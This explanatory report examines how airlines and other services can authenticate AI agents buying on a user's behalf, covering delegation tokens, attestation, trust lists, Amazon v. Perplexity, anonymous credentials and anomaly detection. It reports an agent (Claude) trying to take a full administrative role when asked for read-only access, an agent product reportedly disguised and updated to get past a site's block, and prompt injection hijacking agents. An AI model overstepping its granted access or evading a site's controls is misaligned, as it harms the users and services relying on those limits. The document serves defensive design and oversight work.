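The harness can do this check better than the model. It can accept instructions only from an account or device that Ana has registered, and label messages from everyone else as information. Anyone can copy a display name, but the account identifier behind it is usually harder to fake. If Ana really has lost her phone, she should have to go through the same recovery procedure as for a lost password. This is less convenient but safer than letting a language model judge whether a message sounds like her.

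If Ana and her colleagues all write to one agent in a shared chat, the harness also has to record who may approve what. The agent can use a company directory to find the right colleague's address, but being listed there doesn't entitle that colleague to spend Ana's 400 euros.

### A customer who plans to deny the purchase

Suppose a customer called Max opens an account in his real name, approves a 390-euro ticket and has his agent buy it. All the checks pass because the permission is real. After the flight, Max tells his card company that he never approved the purchase.

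A verified identity lets the airline hold Max accountable by refusing him next time, disputing his claim or going to court. Otsuka and colleagues note that an AI agent has no legal personality, so its delegated authority must trace back to a person or organization that does. In April 2026 they found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies AI systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

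Max can exploit the other kinds of failure by falsely claiming that a thief copied his token or that a web page misled his agent. With a bearer token, the airline's records would show a valid token and a purchase within the limit whether or not he was lying, so the airline couldn't use them to tell a dishonest customer from an honest victim.

More specific approval makes the false story harder to maintain. If Max approved the exact flight and passenger on a screen that no language model controls, he can't plausibly blame a prompt injection for changing them. He could still claim that someone had taken over his phone. Evidence from outside the protocol, such as the airport's record that Max boarded the plane, may then be more useful.

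Identity gives much less accountability when the account is fraudulent, because a criminal who opens an account with somebody else's documents leaves a trail to the victim. The bank's signature on a verifiable credential shows only that the bank issued the statement, so the signature is valid even if the bank was deceived, and every service that relies on the bank will repeat its mistake.

Cheap identities cause a related problem, which security researchers call a Sybil attack: one person pretends to be many. Let c be the cost of a new account and g what a fraudster gains from it, on average, before the airline blocks it. The fraud pays whenever

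g > c

If an account costs 2 euros to open and brings in 300, then 50 accounts cost 100 euros and bring in 15,000. Even if the airline blocks each account after its first theft, it still loses the money, and the fraudster can replace a blocked account for 2 euros.

The airline can raise c by checking documents or asking for a deposit, or lower g by setting small limits for new accounts. Both measures also burden honest newcomers. Blocking keys instead of accounts would help little, because a program can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second.

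The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies' systems, which found 144 of them for every human identity. To hold people accountable, an airline needs to know which agents belong to the same person, and that person must have something to lose.

### Measuring the software

A service might also want to know that the agent is running the software it claims to run. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware or a platform about which software is running. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can store a summary of the software loaded since the computer was switched on.

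Before each program starts, the program already running computes the new program's hash and sends it to the chip. The chip combines that hash with its current value to get a new value, much as a macaroon combines each limit with the previous signature. The table below uses the same toy calculation as the macaroon example, with the chip's value starting at 0.

| Program about to start | Its hash | Chip's value, approved software | Chip's value, altered harness |
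|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 123 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| Operating system | 456 | 700 | 700 |
| Harness | 789 (approved) or 790 (altered) | 348 | 300 |

No program can set the value to 348 directly, because the chip only adds to the existing value until the computer restarts. Real chips use hashes so long that nobody can find a different program with the same result by searching.

To check the software, the airline sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with its current value, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has vouched for. The airline then compares the value with a list of approved ones. The agent's maker can also tie a signing key to the software, so that the chip uses the key only while its value is 348. A thief who altered the harness to remove a spending limit could then no longer use the key.

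The same approach could cover the model. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches the description. Measuring the weights file would provide one. But if the harness runs on Ana's laptop and the model runs on a company's servers, each computer needs its own attestation.

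Approved software can still follow a planted instruction. Reading a web page doesn't change the agent's program, so the chip's value is 348 both before and after. The value also doesn't depend on who types the instructions. Attestation helps against altered software and, with a key that stays in the chip, against theft, but it does little about a misled agent or a dishonest customer. It can also exclude honest people. For example, if Ana has changed one line of her free harness to make it scroll more slowly, her laptop reports 300 instead of 348.

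Researchers have also published attacks that broke the guarantees of some security chips and processors, often by getting physical access to the machine. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) puts the cost of extracting a key from a TPM at a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. That wouldn't be worth spending to steal one 400-euro ticket, but a key that signs for all of an agent company's customers would be worth far more.

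### If someone can forge the signatures

Key-bound tokens, mandates and attestation all assume that nobody can work out a secret key from the matching public key. That has become less certain for some widely used algorithms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a software bug won't remove them.

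The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, algorithms designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and didn't mention signatures. So their statement alone doesn't show whether an impostor could forge an agent's signature. A weakness in encryption, for example, might expose Ana's card number without letting anyone sign as her agent.

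The US government had given slightly more detail three days earlier. The NSA, the signals intelligence agency, said in a joint statement with two other federal offices that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also published technical advice telling organizations to record which algorithms they use for signatures and certificates as well as for encryption.

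Outside experts have tried to infer the rest from that advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the algorithms it singles out include the elliptic curve P-256 and Ed25519's family, but not RSA, another, older signature method. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Garrett reached a similar view of P-256 but was less sure about Ed25519, which the NSA may have listed only because it had never recommended it.

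Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that such inferences might be wrong, since the people who know the details can't discuss them. But a decision by Google gives the inference about P-256 some support. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Certificate authorities confirm which public key belongs to which website, and they sign those confirmations with their own keys. Google would have little reason to set such a short deadline if it were worried only about encryption.

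If Valsorda is right, the consequences for agents could be serious. Operators commonly sign Web Bot Auth requests with Ed25519, and software for key-bound tokens and mandates often uses P-256. Because operators publish their public keys, an attacker who could compute the secret key from the public one wouldn't have to break into anything. A security chip wouldn't help, because the attacker wouldn't need the copy of the secret key inside it.

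No one knows how much it would cost to break P-256. Garrett reasons that if it costs more than extracting a key from a TPM, a weak key in the chip may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. If the attack is expensive, attackers would also target the most valuable keys first. The key an agent uses for one purchase is worth a few hundred euros, while an issuer's key could sign permissions for every customer. Google is following a similar order. Chrome will first reject P-256 keys at certificate authorities and, as Garrett points out, will keep accepting them for individual websites.

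Macaroons should be harder to forge, because HMAC uses a shared secret and has no public key for an attacker to work from. But a macaroon usually travels over an encrypted connection, and many of these connections use elliptic curves to set up the encryption key. Someone who recorded the traffic might later decrypt it and read the macaroon. By then, a permission that expired at 6:00 would be useless, but a long-lived one might still work.

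### Replacing the algorithms

The signatures can already be replaced with ML-DSA, a signature algorithm in NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards after assessing recent research published by Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI, supported moving to the standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

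An algorithm designed to resist quantum computers can still be insecure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using a Claude model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no systems in use, but it is a reason to build agent protocols so that operators can change algorithms without redesigning everything else.

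Switching to ML-DSA will take some work, partly because its signatures are much larger. The smallest is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Agents often send signatures in request headers, and many web servers limit header size. A request with an operator's signature, a token signed by an issuer and a proof from the agent would need three of the larger signatures. Older hardware is another obstacle. Garrett says most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, which signs much more slowly. Where ML-DSA isn't yet possible, Valsorda recommends longer RSA keys or the larger curve P-384 as a temporary measure.

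Adding the new ML-DSA signatures won't protect the airline until it stops accepting the old P-256 ones, because an attacker can forge a P-256 signature and ignore ML-DSA. Once it does stop, every honest agent that hasn't been updated will fail the check, and Ana may not get her ticket because her laptop is four years old.

An old signature may still verify but become weak evidence once signatures of that kind are practical to forge. Suppose Max approves a mandate with a P-256 key in 2026 and disputes the charge in 2028. If forging P-256 signatures has become practical by then, he can argue that the airline produced the mandate afterwards. The airline would need separate evidence that the mandate existed in 2026, such as a dated copy held by the card company or a timestamp signed with a stronger algorithm.

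## Who decides which agents are recognized, and at what cost?

Even with an unbreakable signature algorithm, the airline has to decide whose signatures to accept. It has no reason to sell Ana a seat if it can't trust the key's owner, so it needs a trust list, a record of the issuers and operators whose keys it accepts. The airline can keep this list itself, but with thousands of operators it will probably rely on someone else's, and whoever keeps that list will have a lot of influence over which agents can do business.

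### Four ways to keep the list

A network company such as Cloudflare can keep the list of recognized agents for many websites, so one decision can affect an operator almost everywhere. In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots and added rules to block its undeclared crawling, based on tests it had run and a standard it had written. In a notice quoted by OSnews, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of changing its User-Agent and network addresses to hide, and of ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists pages a website asks crawlers to avoid. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* gave ChatGPT as the better example because it followed a test site's instruction to stop. According to Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot*, Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages for users in real time,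 which it didn't consider crawling.

Each company decides which of its own agents to recognize. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from a company that builds identity software, recommends that the organization owning an agent manage the agent's keys centrally, from issuing them to revoking them. If an airline's rebooking agent misbehaves, the airline can cut it off without consulting anyone. But other companies have no particular reason to accept the airline's word about its agents. For this, SpruceID proposes trust registries shared by several organizations, which someone would have to run.

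Payment networks can keep a list too, as Visa does with its registry of approved agents. An agent that isn't in the registry can still read fares, but a merchant that relies on Visa's approval may refuse to sell to it. Ana's bank can also decline the payment, even if Visa has approved the agent.

The fourth arrangement has no central list. An owner can create a decentralized identifier (DID) without anyone's approval, and the DID points to a document containing the owner's public keys. *Re* (astral100, 2026), a comment to NIST whose main author is an AI agent, describes how this works on the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky. An agent publishes a record naming its operator, and the operator publishes a matching one. Outsiders trust the connection only if both records exist, and either party can end it by deleting its record. Independent labelers publish opinions of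 accounts, and users choose which labelers to follow.

Anyone can create a DID, so having one is not evidence of honesty. A DID becomes useful once the airline has dealt with the same identifier for a while, or once someone the airline trusts has vouched for it.

| Arrangement | Who admits an agent | Who can refuse it | Who can revoke its recognition | Ana's homemade agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
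| Network company's list | The network company | The network company or the website | The network company | Probably not on the list |
| Employer's identity provider | The employer | The employer or the program the agent contacts | The employer | Not covered |
| Payment network's registry | The payment network | The network or the merchant; the bank can decline the payment | The payment network | Not on the list unless the network approves it |
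| Decentralized identifier | The agent's operator | Each service | The agent or its operator can delete a declaration; a labeler can change its label | Can join, but starts with no reputation |

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website may also refuse an agent that its customer wants to use. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon in the customer's account. Amazon wants the assistant to identify itself and to stay out if Amazon says so.

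In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon said it asked Perplexity in early August to disclose the agent, and set up a technical barrier after Perplexity refused. It said that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the barrier.

Amazon wanted disclosure for several reasons. A store that can't tell which sessions come from agents can't monitor them or restrict the harmful ones. Security researchers had shown that planted text could hijack Comet. Amazon also complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, which would damage customers' trust in the store. It sued on 4 November.

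Perplexity told the appeals court in April 2026 that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

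Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* makes the technical case for letting users choose their software. Browsers have misreported their names for years because websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognize. Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same code as Chrome, often send Chrome's name for this reason. If a store's terms can require an AI browser to identify itself and accept being blocked, another site's terms could require the same of a browser that blocks ads.

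The comparison with Vivaldi is only partly convincing, because a person using Vivaldi still chooses what to buy. Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing when software is choosing. But its letter also demanded that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents, so disclosure could easily have led to Amazon blocking Comet. Even a perfect delegation token for every purchase wouldn't have settled the dispute, and it would have made Comet easier to block.

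In the first ruling, on 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision under which a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that party. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

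On 4 August, a panel of that court threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as what to click. Only the browser on the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that this word means a person. They reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so it is the customer who accesses Amazon. The panel also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals.

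Amazon's lawyer argued that cutting the connection to Perplexity stops the shopping, so the customer can't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could avoid this objection by shipping a smaller model that runs on the customer's machine. But it concedes that traffic from a customer's computer doesn't prove the customer is directing it, since the browser's maker could send its own commands.

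The ruling depends on how Perplexity built its product. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns that an agent that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers might get a different result. The ruling may therefore protect the agent on Ana's laptop better than a commercial assistant in a data center, whereas trust lists tend to favor the commercial assistant.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking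 law.

Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse agent the evening before, partly because Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. An Amazon spokesperson compared the obligation to that of online travel agencies, which respect an airline's decision about whether to take part. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks later, though there is no evidence that the block prompted this.

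Whether an agent must identify itself is still unsettled. The August opinion addressed only who "accesses" a computer, and a footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. That may shift the legal risk to customers. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He sees no easy answer, because websites need the power to keep out attackers but will claim more of it than they need. If the airline's terms required agents to identify themselves, Ana could lose her account for using one that didn't.

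### What the standards bodies have settled

None of the standards work so far determines which agents a public website should trust. Booth and colleagues published NIST's concept paper as a draft on 5 February 2026. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI", still describes a potential project. The center is asking what the project's scope should be and whether a demonstration would be the best way to proceed. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October as the second post in a NIST blog series on agent identity, can guide designers but isn't binding.

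Commenters on NIST's concept paper disagreed about a question that matters to Ana. NIST had asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizations. SpruceID said yes, so that people can trace each action to an organization and hold it accountable. astral100 wants identities to be portable, so that an operator can leave a provider without losing the agent's name and history. astral100 also asks NIST to reconsider its decision to postpone work on outside agents.

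SpruceID's answer makes sense for a company's own fleet of agents. But if Ana bought a new laptop, her agent might no longer be recognized. She would be better off with a lasting identity of her own and a separate key for each device, so she could replace a key without having to establish her identity again.

| Work | Status | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper | Draft, with a summary of comments | The project starts with agents inside enterprises | Outside agents, and what the project will produce |
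| NIST design tenets | Blog post, October 2026 | No binding rule | Which tenets a later standard will adopt |
| IETF, Web Bot Auth | Working group draft | In draft form, how operators sign requests and publish keys | Which operators to trust, and whether the user agreed |
| IETF, token exchange (RFC 8693) | Finished standard | How a token can name both a user and an agent | Which agents may act for which users |
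| OpenID Foundation white paper | Published analysis | No new protocol; it finds that existing standards work within one organization | Delegation and revocation across companies |

The technical groups have mostly standardized how to express a claim and left each company to decide whether to believe it. This lets an airline, for example, set its own policy, but it also gives large companies an opportunity to control the list of recognized agents that everyone else uses.

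### A few companies at the gate

Critics worry that those who keep these lists will favor themselves. Amazon has its own AI tools and earns money from ads that an outside agent can ignore. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, argues that big companies too often use the hacking law to bully small developers. According to the August opinion, an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

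Shared lists are still useful because a small hotel can't investigate every agent company itself. If a thief steals a company's keys, removing that company from the list can protect thousands of websites within minutes. The hotel can also overrule the list if its provider allows it, as Akamai does, but this safeguard is limited because many website owners never change the default settings. It would help if list keepers published their criteria, explained removals and heard appeals, and if websites could easily combine several lists.

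Self-hosted agents are a harder case, since few list keepers will assess a program that one person modified on a laptop. But the airline may not need their assessment. If its own server issues the agent's token, the airline knows what Ana has allowed without knowing who wrote the software. Her agent is shut out only if the airline also requires an approved product or attestation. Educated Guesswork objects to attestation on the web because it lets sites stop people from running software of their choice.

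Recognition can also make people easier to track, especially if an agent uses one key everywhere. Ana can prevent this by using a different key for each site, but an issuer that vouches for all the keys might still learn where she uses them. For example, if the airline asks Ana's bank whether her credential is still valid, the bank learns that she is shopping for flights.

SpruceID recommends status lists to avoid such inquiries. The bank publishes a long list of ones and zeros, with one position for each credential. The airline downloads the whole list and looks up Ana's position, so the bank doesn't learn which customer the airline is checking. But if Ana shows the same position number to every site, the sites can use it to match their records about her. To prevent this, the bank would have to give her several credentials, each with its own position.

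### Membership without a name

An anonymous credential shows that its holder belongs to a group, such as the customers of a particular agent company, without revealing which member it is. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, can provide something similar. The issuer signs a number without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside.

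In a toy version, the company's public key is the pair 3 and 33, and its secret number is 7. The company signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and comparing the remainder with the original number.

| Step | Who | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a random token, 19, and hide it with a second random number, 2 | Ana's agent | 19 × 2³ = 152 | 20 |
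| Sign the hidden number | The company | 20⁷ = 1,280,000,000 | 26 |
| Divide by 2 to uncover the signature on 19 | Ana's agent | 26 ÷ 2 = 13 | 13 |
| Check the token 19 and signature 13 | The airline | 13³ = 2,197 | 19 |

Dividing by 2 works because signing turns the factor 2³ back into 2. The company knows that Ana is a customer because she logs in before it signs. But it sees only the number 20, and later the airline sees only 19 and 13. Even if the two companies shared their records, they couldn't match these numbers, because other tokens could also have produced 20. For example, a token of 23 hidden with the number 4 also gives 20 (23 × 4³ = 1,472, which leaves a remainder of 20). Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also sign a hash of the token, because otherwise a forger could choose a signature first and calculate a token to fit it.

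The company could limit how often an agent uses its membership by signing only ten tokens a day for each customer. The airline records each token it receives and refuses any that has been used before. Suppose a thief wants to try 10,000 stolen passwords, and each attempt requires a token. With one account, this would take 1,000 days. Finishing in one day would take 1,000 accounts, which would cost 2,000 euros at 2 euros each. The limit makes the attack slower or more expensive without the airline learning anyone's identity.

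More advanced schemes replace the supply of tokens with one reusable credential containing a secret. For each visit, Ana's agent computes a tag from the secret, the website's name, the date and a counter from 1 to 10. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is valid and the counter is in range. An eleventh visit to the airline in one day would have to reuse a counter value, which would produce a tag the airline already had. Tags for different sites don't match, so the airline and the hotel can't use them to link her visits. The IETF proposal by Rescorla and Barnes for anonymous bot authentication has a similar aim.

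Anonymity makes it much harder to hold anyone accountable. If an agent using token 19 tries to break into Ana's account, the airline can refuse that token next time but can't find out from the company who held it. The company can stop signing tokens for a customer it has caught, but it can't cancel those the customer already holds without also canceling other people's. Customers can also sell or lend their tokens. Some designs let a trusted party identify a token's holder after serious abuse, but honest users then have to trust that party not to identify them too.

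Even with these methods, the airline still has to choose which issuers' tokens to accept. If Ana's issuer had only three customers, its name alone would nearly identify her. An anonymous token suits an agent that is comparing fares, when the airline mainly needs protection from excessive traffic, but it can't show that Ana agreed to pay 390 euros. To book the seat, the agent has to present her permission and put a passenger's name on the ticket.

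## What should a service do when credentials are missing or not enough?

Ana's agent may give the airline no credential. If it works inside her browser, where she is already logged in, the airline receives her cookies, her account name and her home internet address, just as it would if she were clicking. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that such an agent may be impossible to tell apart from the customer. The airline can try to work out who or what is clicking, or it can limit what any visitor may do without further proof.

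### Classifying the visitor or controlling the act

Services may need behavioral detection because agents identify themselves only if they choose to. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that don't take part in Web Bot Auth. Agents that do take part can still choose which requests to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend behavioral fingerprints as a fallback for unsigned traffic. A website that recognized an agent partway through a session could block it, show it a different version of the site or apply special rules.

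Detecting agents helps an airline that bans them or wants to count them. It doesn't help much with Ana's account, because it doesn't show that she sent the agent. Loosemore makes the same objection and proposes controlling actions instead. The airline would check a credential if there is one and limit consequential actions, whoever or whatever requests them. It would treat a valid login as evidence that the visitor controls the account, but not that the visitor is human.

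Limits of this kind work equally well against a thief typing by hand, a thief's agent, and Ana's own agent after it has been hijacked. They keep working when an update changes how an agent scrolls. But they also restrict Ana when she books a flight herself.

The briefing isn't entirely consistent on this point. Its diagram of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which could work for a channel that only agents use. On the ordinary website, the rule would shut out every human customer, because people's browsers don't sign requests.

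### Caps, delays, receipts and reversal

A spending cap is the simplest control. The airline might refuse to charge more than 400 euros a day to a saved card unless Ana confirms the purchase. The airline's own software has to enforce the cap, because an agent could ignore a limit in its instructions. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow that puts the limit outside the model. The agent in the demonstration had permission to make refunds under $25, so it could make one of $18.

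A delay gives Ana time to object. If somebody changes the bank account to which the airline sends her refunds, the airline can wait 48 hours before using the new account and meanwhile send a warning to the phone number and email address it already had. This works only if she reads the warning in time, and a delay doesn't help with a flight that leaves in three hours.

Ana can use a receipt to see what happened in her name and how to challenge it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) shows why separate records may not be enough. A shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop's record shows an order from the shopper's account, the AI company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge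 to the instruction. The agent may also have held a valid token, because the shopper had given general approval for purchases weeks earlier.

To avoid this, the airline's receipt could include a transaction number that the agent's operator and the card company also record. It should also state whether the airline relied on a signed permission or only a logged-in session. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

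The last control is undoing the act. The airline can cancel a ticket and resell the seat if it hears from Ana soon enough, but it probably can't recover a refund that a thief has already withdrawn. The airline therefore has to check less before acts that are easier to undo.

### Asking Ana

Before an action that is expensive or hard to undo, the airline can ask Ana for a fresh confirmation. The request has to reach her through a separate channel, because an agent that controls her browser could click "yes" on the page. An app on her phone could show the flight, passenger and price, and accept her approval for that purchase only. A code sent by email would be weaker if the agent can also read her email.

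People stop reading permission requests when they get too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

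Anthropic was arguing for an automated check in its own product, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, so they may have been unusually careless. But Willison, who points out that the check still missed 11%, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real. Ana might do better than the testers because the airline would ask her a few times a year rather than dozens of times in an afternoon.

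How the airline words the question probably matters too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that people check a whole plan more carefully than single steps. But a whole plan can also hide individual decisions. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of a paper by UK regulators, describes "action bundling", in which an agent combines steps that would normally be separate consumer decisions. If the agent has added insurance and a seat fee to Ana's flight, a button labelled "approve 430 euros" covers three decisions, so the screen should list all three.

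### Three requests, with and without a credential

Suppose an agent on Ana's account tries to look at fares, buy a 390-euro ticket and change the bank details for refunds. The middle column covers the case where the agent holds the permission she signed for one flight at up to 400 euros. The right-hand column covers the case where it has only her logged-in browser.

| Request | With Ana's signed permission | With only a logged-in session |
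|---|---|---|
| Look at fares | Allow, with a limit on the number of requests | Allow, with the same limit |
| Buy a 390-euro ticket | Allow after checking the permission; send a receipt | Allow if nothing looks unusual; otherwise hold the seat and ask Ana. Send a receipt and allow cancellation |
| Change the bank details | Refuse, because the permission doesn't cover it, and ask Ana to make the change herself | Ask Ana on her phone, warn her old contact addresses and wait 48 hours |

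The credential makes the most difference in the middle row. At two in the morning, an agent that has one can buy the ticket without waking Ana. An agent without one may have to wait until she answers, so the airline should hold the seat at the same price for a few hours if it can. Letting agents with credentials skip the question also gives honest operators a reason to support credentials.

The airline doesn't need to know who is looking at fares, but it should ask Ana about any request involving bank details. It should do so whether the visitor is an agent or a person, since a human thief could do the same damage.

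### What a wrong guess costs

"Unusual" in the middle row could mean a high score from a behavioral detector. The airline then has to choose between blocking the purchase and asking Ana about it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate that choice.

Suppose 100,000 agents without credentials each try to buy a 390-euro ticket, and 100 of them are impostors. A fraud costs the airline 390 euros, and a lost honest sale costs it 40 euros in profit. Asking the customer to confirm costs 5 cents. When used, this stops 90% of frauds but loses 10% of honest sales, mostly because the customer is asleep and doesn't answer. The strong detector and the weak one both wrongly flag 1% of honest agents. The strong one catches 95% of impostors, and the weak one catches 11%, the most possible at that false-flag rate when the total variation distance is 0.1.

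| Policy | Total cost, strong detector | Total cost, weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every purchase | €39,000 | €39,000 |
| Block flagged purchases | €41,900 | €74,700 |
| Ask about flagged purchases | €9,700 | €39,200 |
| Ask about every purchase | €408,500 | €408,500 |

Even with the strong detector, blocking flagged purchases costs the airline more than accepting every purchase, because it turns away 999 honest customers to stop 95 thefts. Asking customers to confirm the flagged purchases costs less than a quarter as much as blocking them, since most of the honest customers say yes and get their tickets. With the weak detector, asking is no better than accepting every purchase.

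Let p be the probability that a purchase is fraudulent. Asking is worthwhile when the fraud it prevents outweighs the sales it loses and the cost of the message:

p × 0.9 × 390 > (1 − p) × 0.1 × 40 + 0.05

This holds when p is above about 1.1%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than accepting only when p is above about 9.3%, and even the strong detector's flags are correct slightly less often than that.

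The right response depends on the action requested. Suppose a fraudulent change of bank details costs 3,000 euros, while an honest customer who gives up costs only 5 euros for a call to the help desk. Asking is then worthwhile if more than about one request in 4,900 is fraudulent, so the airline should ask everyone and can ignore the behavioral score.

These results depend heavily on how carefully customers read the question. If they stopped only 13.6% of the frauds, as testers did in Anthropic's study, asking about flagged purchases would cost about 38,000 euros with the strong detector, hardly less than accepting every purchase. Customers would probably notice a purchase they knew nothing about. They are more likely to miss a change that a hijacked agent might make to a booking they were expecting, such as a wrong passenger name.

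The strong detector is also hypothetical. *FP-Agent* detects agents, not impostors, so a perfect version would flag all 100,000 purchases. Blocking them would cost the airline almost 4 million euros in lost honest sales.

### People who browse like software

Some human customers also look automated. A person who uses a screen reader may move through a page with the keyboard and never touch the mouse. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, and a password manager can fill in a field without any keystrokes. Wang and colleagues used missing pointer movement and text that appears all at once, among other signs, to tell agents from people. Their human participants were all undergraduates, who they acknowledge don't represent the full diversity of human behavior.

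As with uncommon harnesses, a low average error rate could hide the problem. Suppose 1% of the airline's human customers use such tools, and the detector wrongly flags half of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall false positive rate is still about 1%. If the airline blocks flagged visitors, half of the customers who depend on these tools can't book a flight.

Asking for confirmation is less harmful, but those customers would have to answer far more often than others. The confirmation screen must also work with a screen reader and allow enough time to respond. The airline could remember that a customer has confirmed similar sessions and stop asking about small purchases. This would also help Ana if her agent always trips the detector, but it would help a thief who used the same agent on her account too, so the airline should keep the spending cap.

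### Checking a known agent's work

Behavioral evidence is easier to interpret once the airline knows which agent it is dealing with and what that agent is supposed to do, because the airline only has to infer whether the agent's actions fit the job, not who sent it. The actions may not fit even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

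The relevant evidence here is the sequence of tools an agent calls and the values it gives them. The pauses and scrolls in *FP-Agent* are of little use. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes two ways to use evidence from tool calls. One is to look for departures from normal execution, and the other is to judge actions against the goals of the task.

For example, the airline's own rebooking agent looks up a passenger from a canceled flight, finds another flight, changes the ticket and sends a message. If it tries to change a ticket for a flight that wasn't canceled, it has exceeded its mandate, and an ordinary rule can block the request. If it sends the message before changing the ticket, it may not have broken any rule, but the order is unusual and somebody should look into it.

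### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this second kind of problem. It needs only a log of tool calls, with their order, inputs and outputs, and not the agent's instructions or reasoning. One example is a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends departments.

1. From past normal runs, TraceAegis works out which tools come before which. Tools that can appear in either order, such as those for orthopedics and psychiatry, go on the same level.
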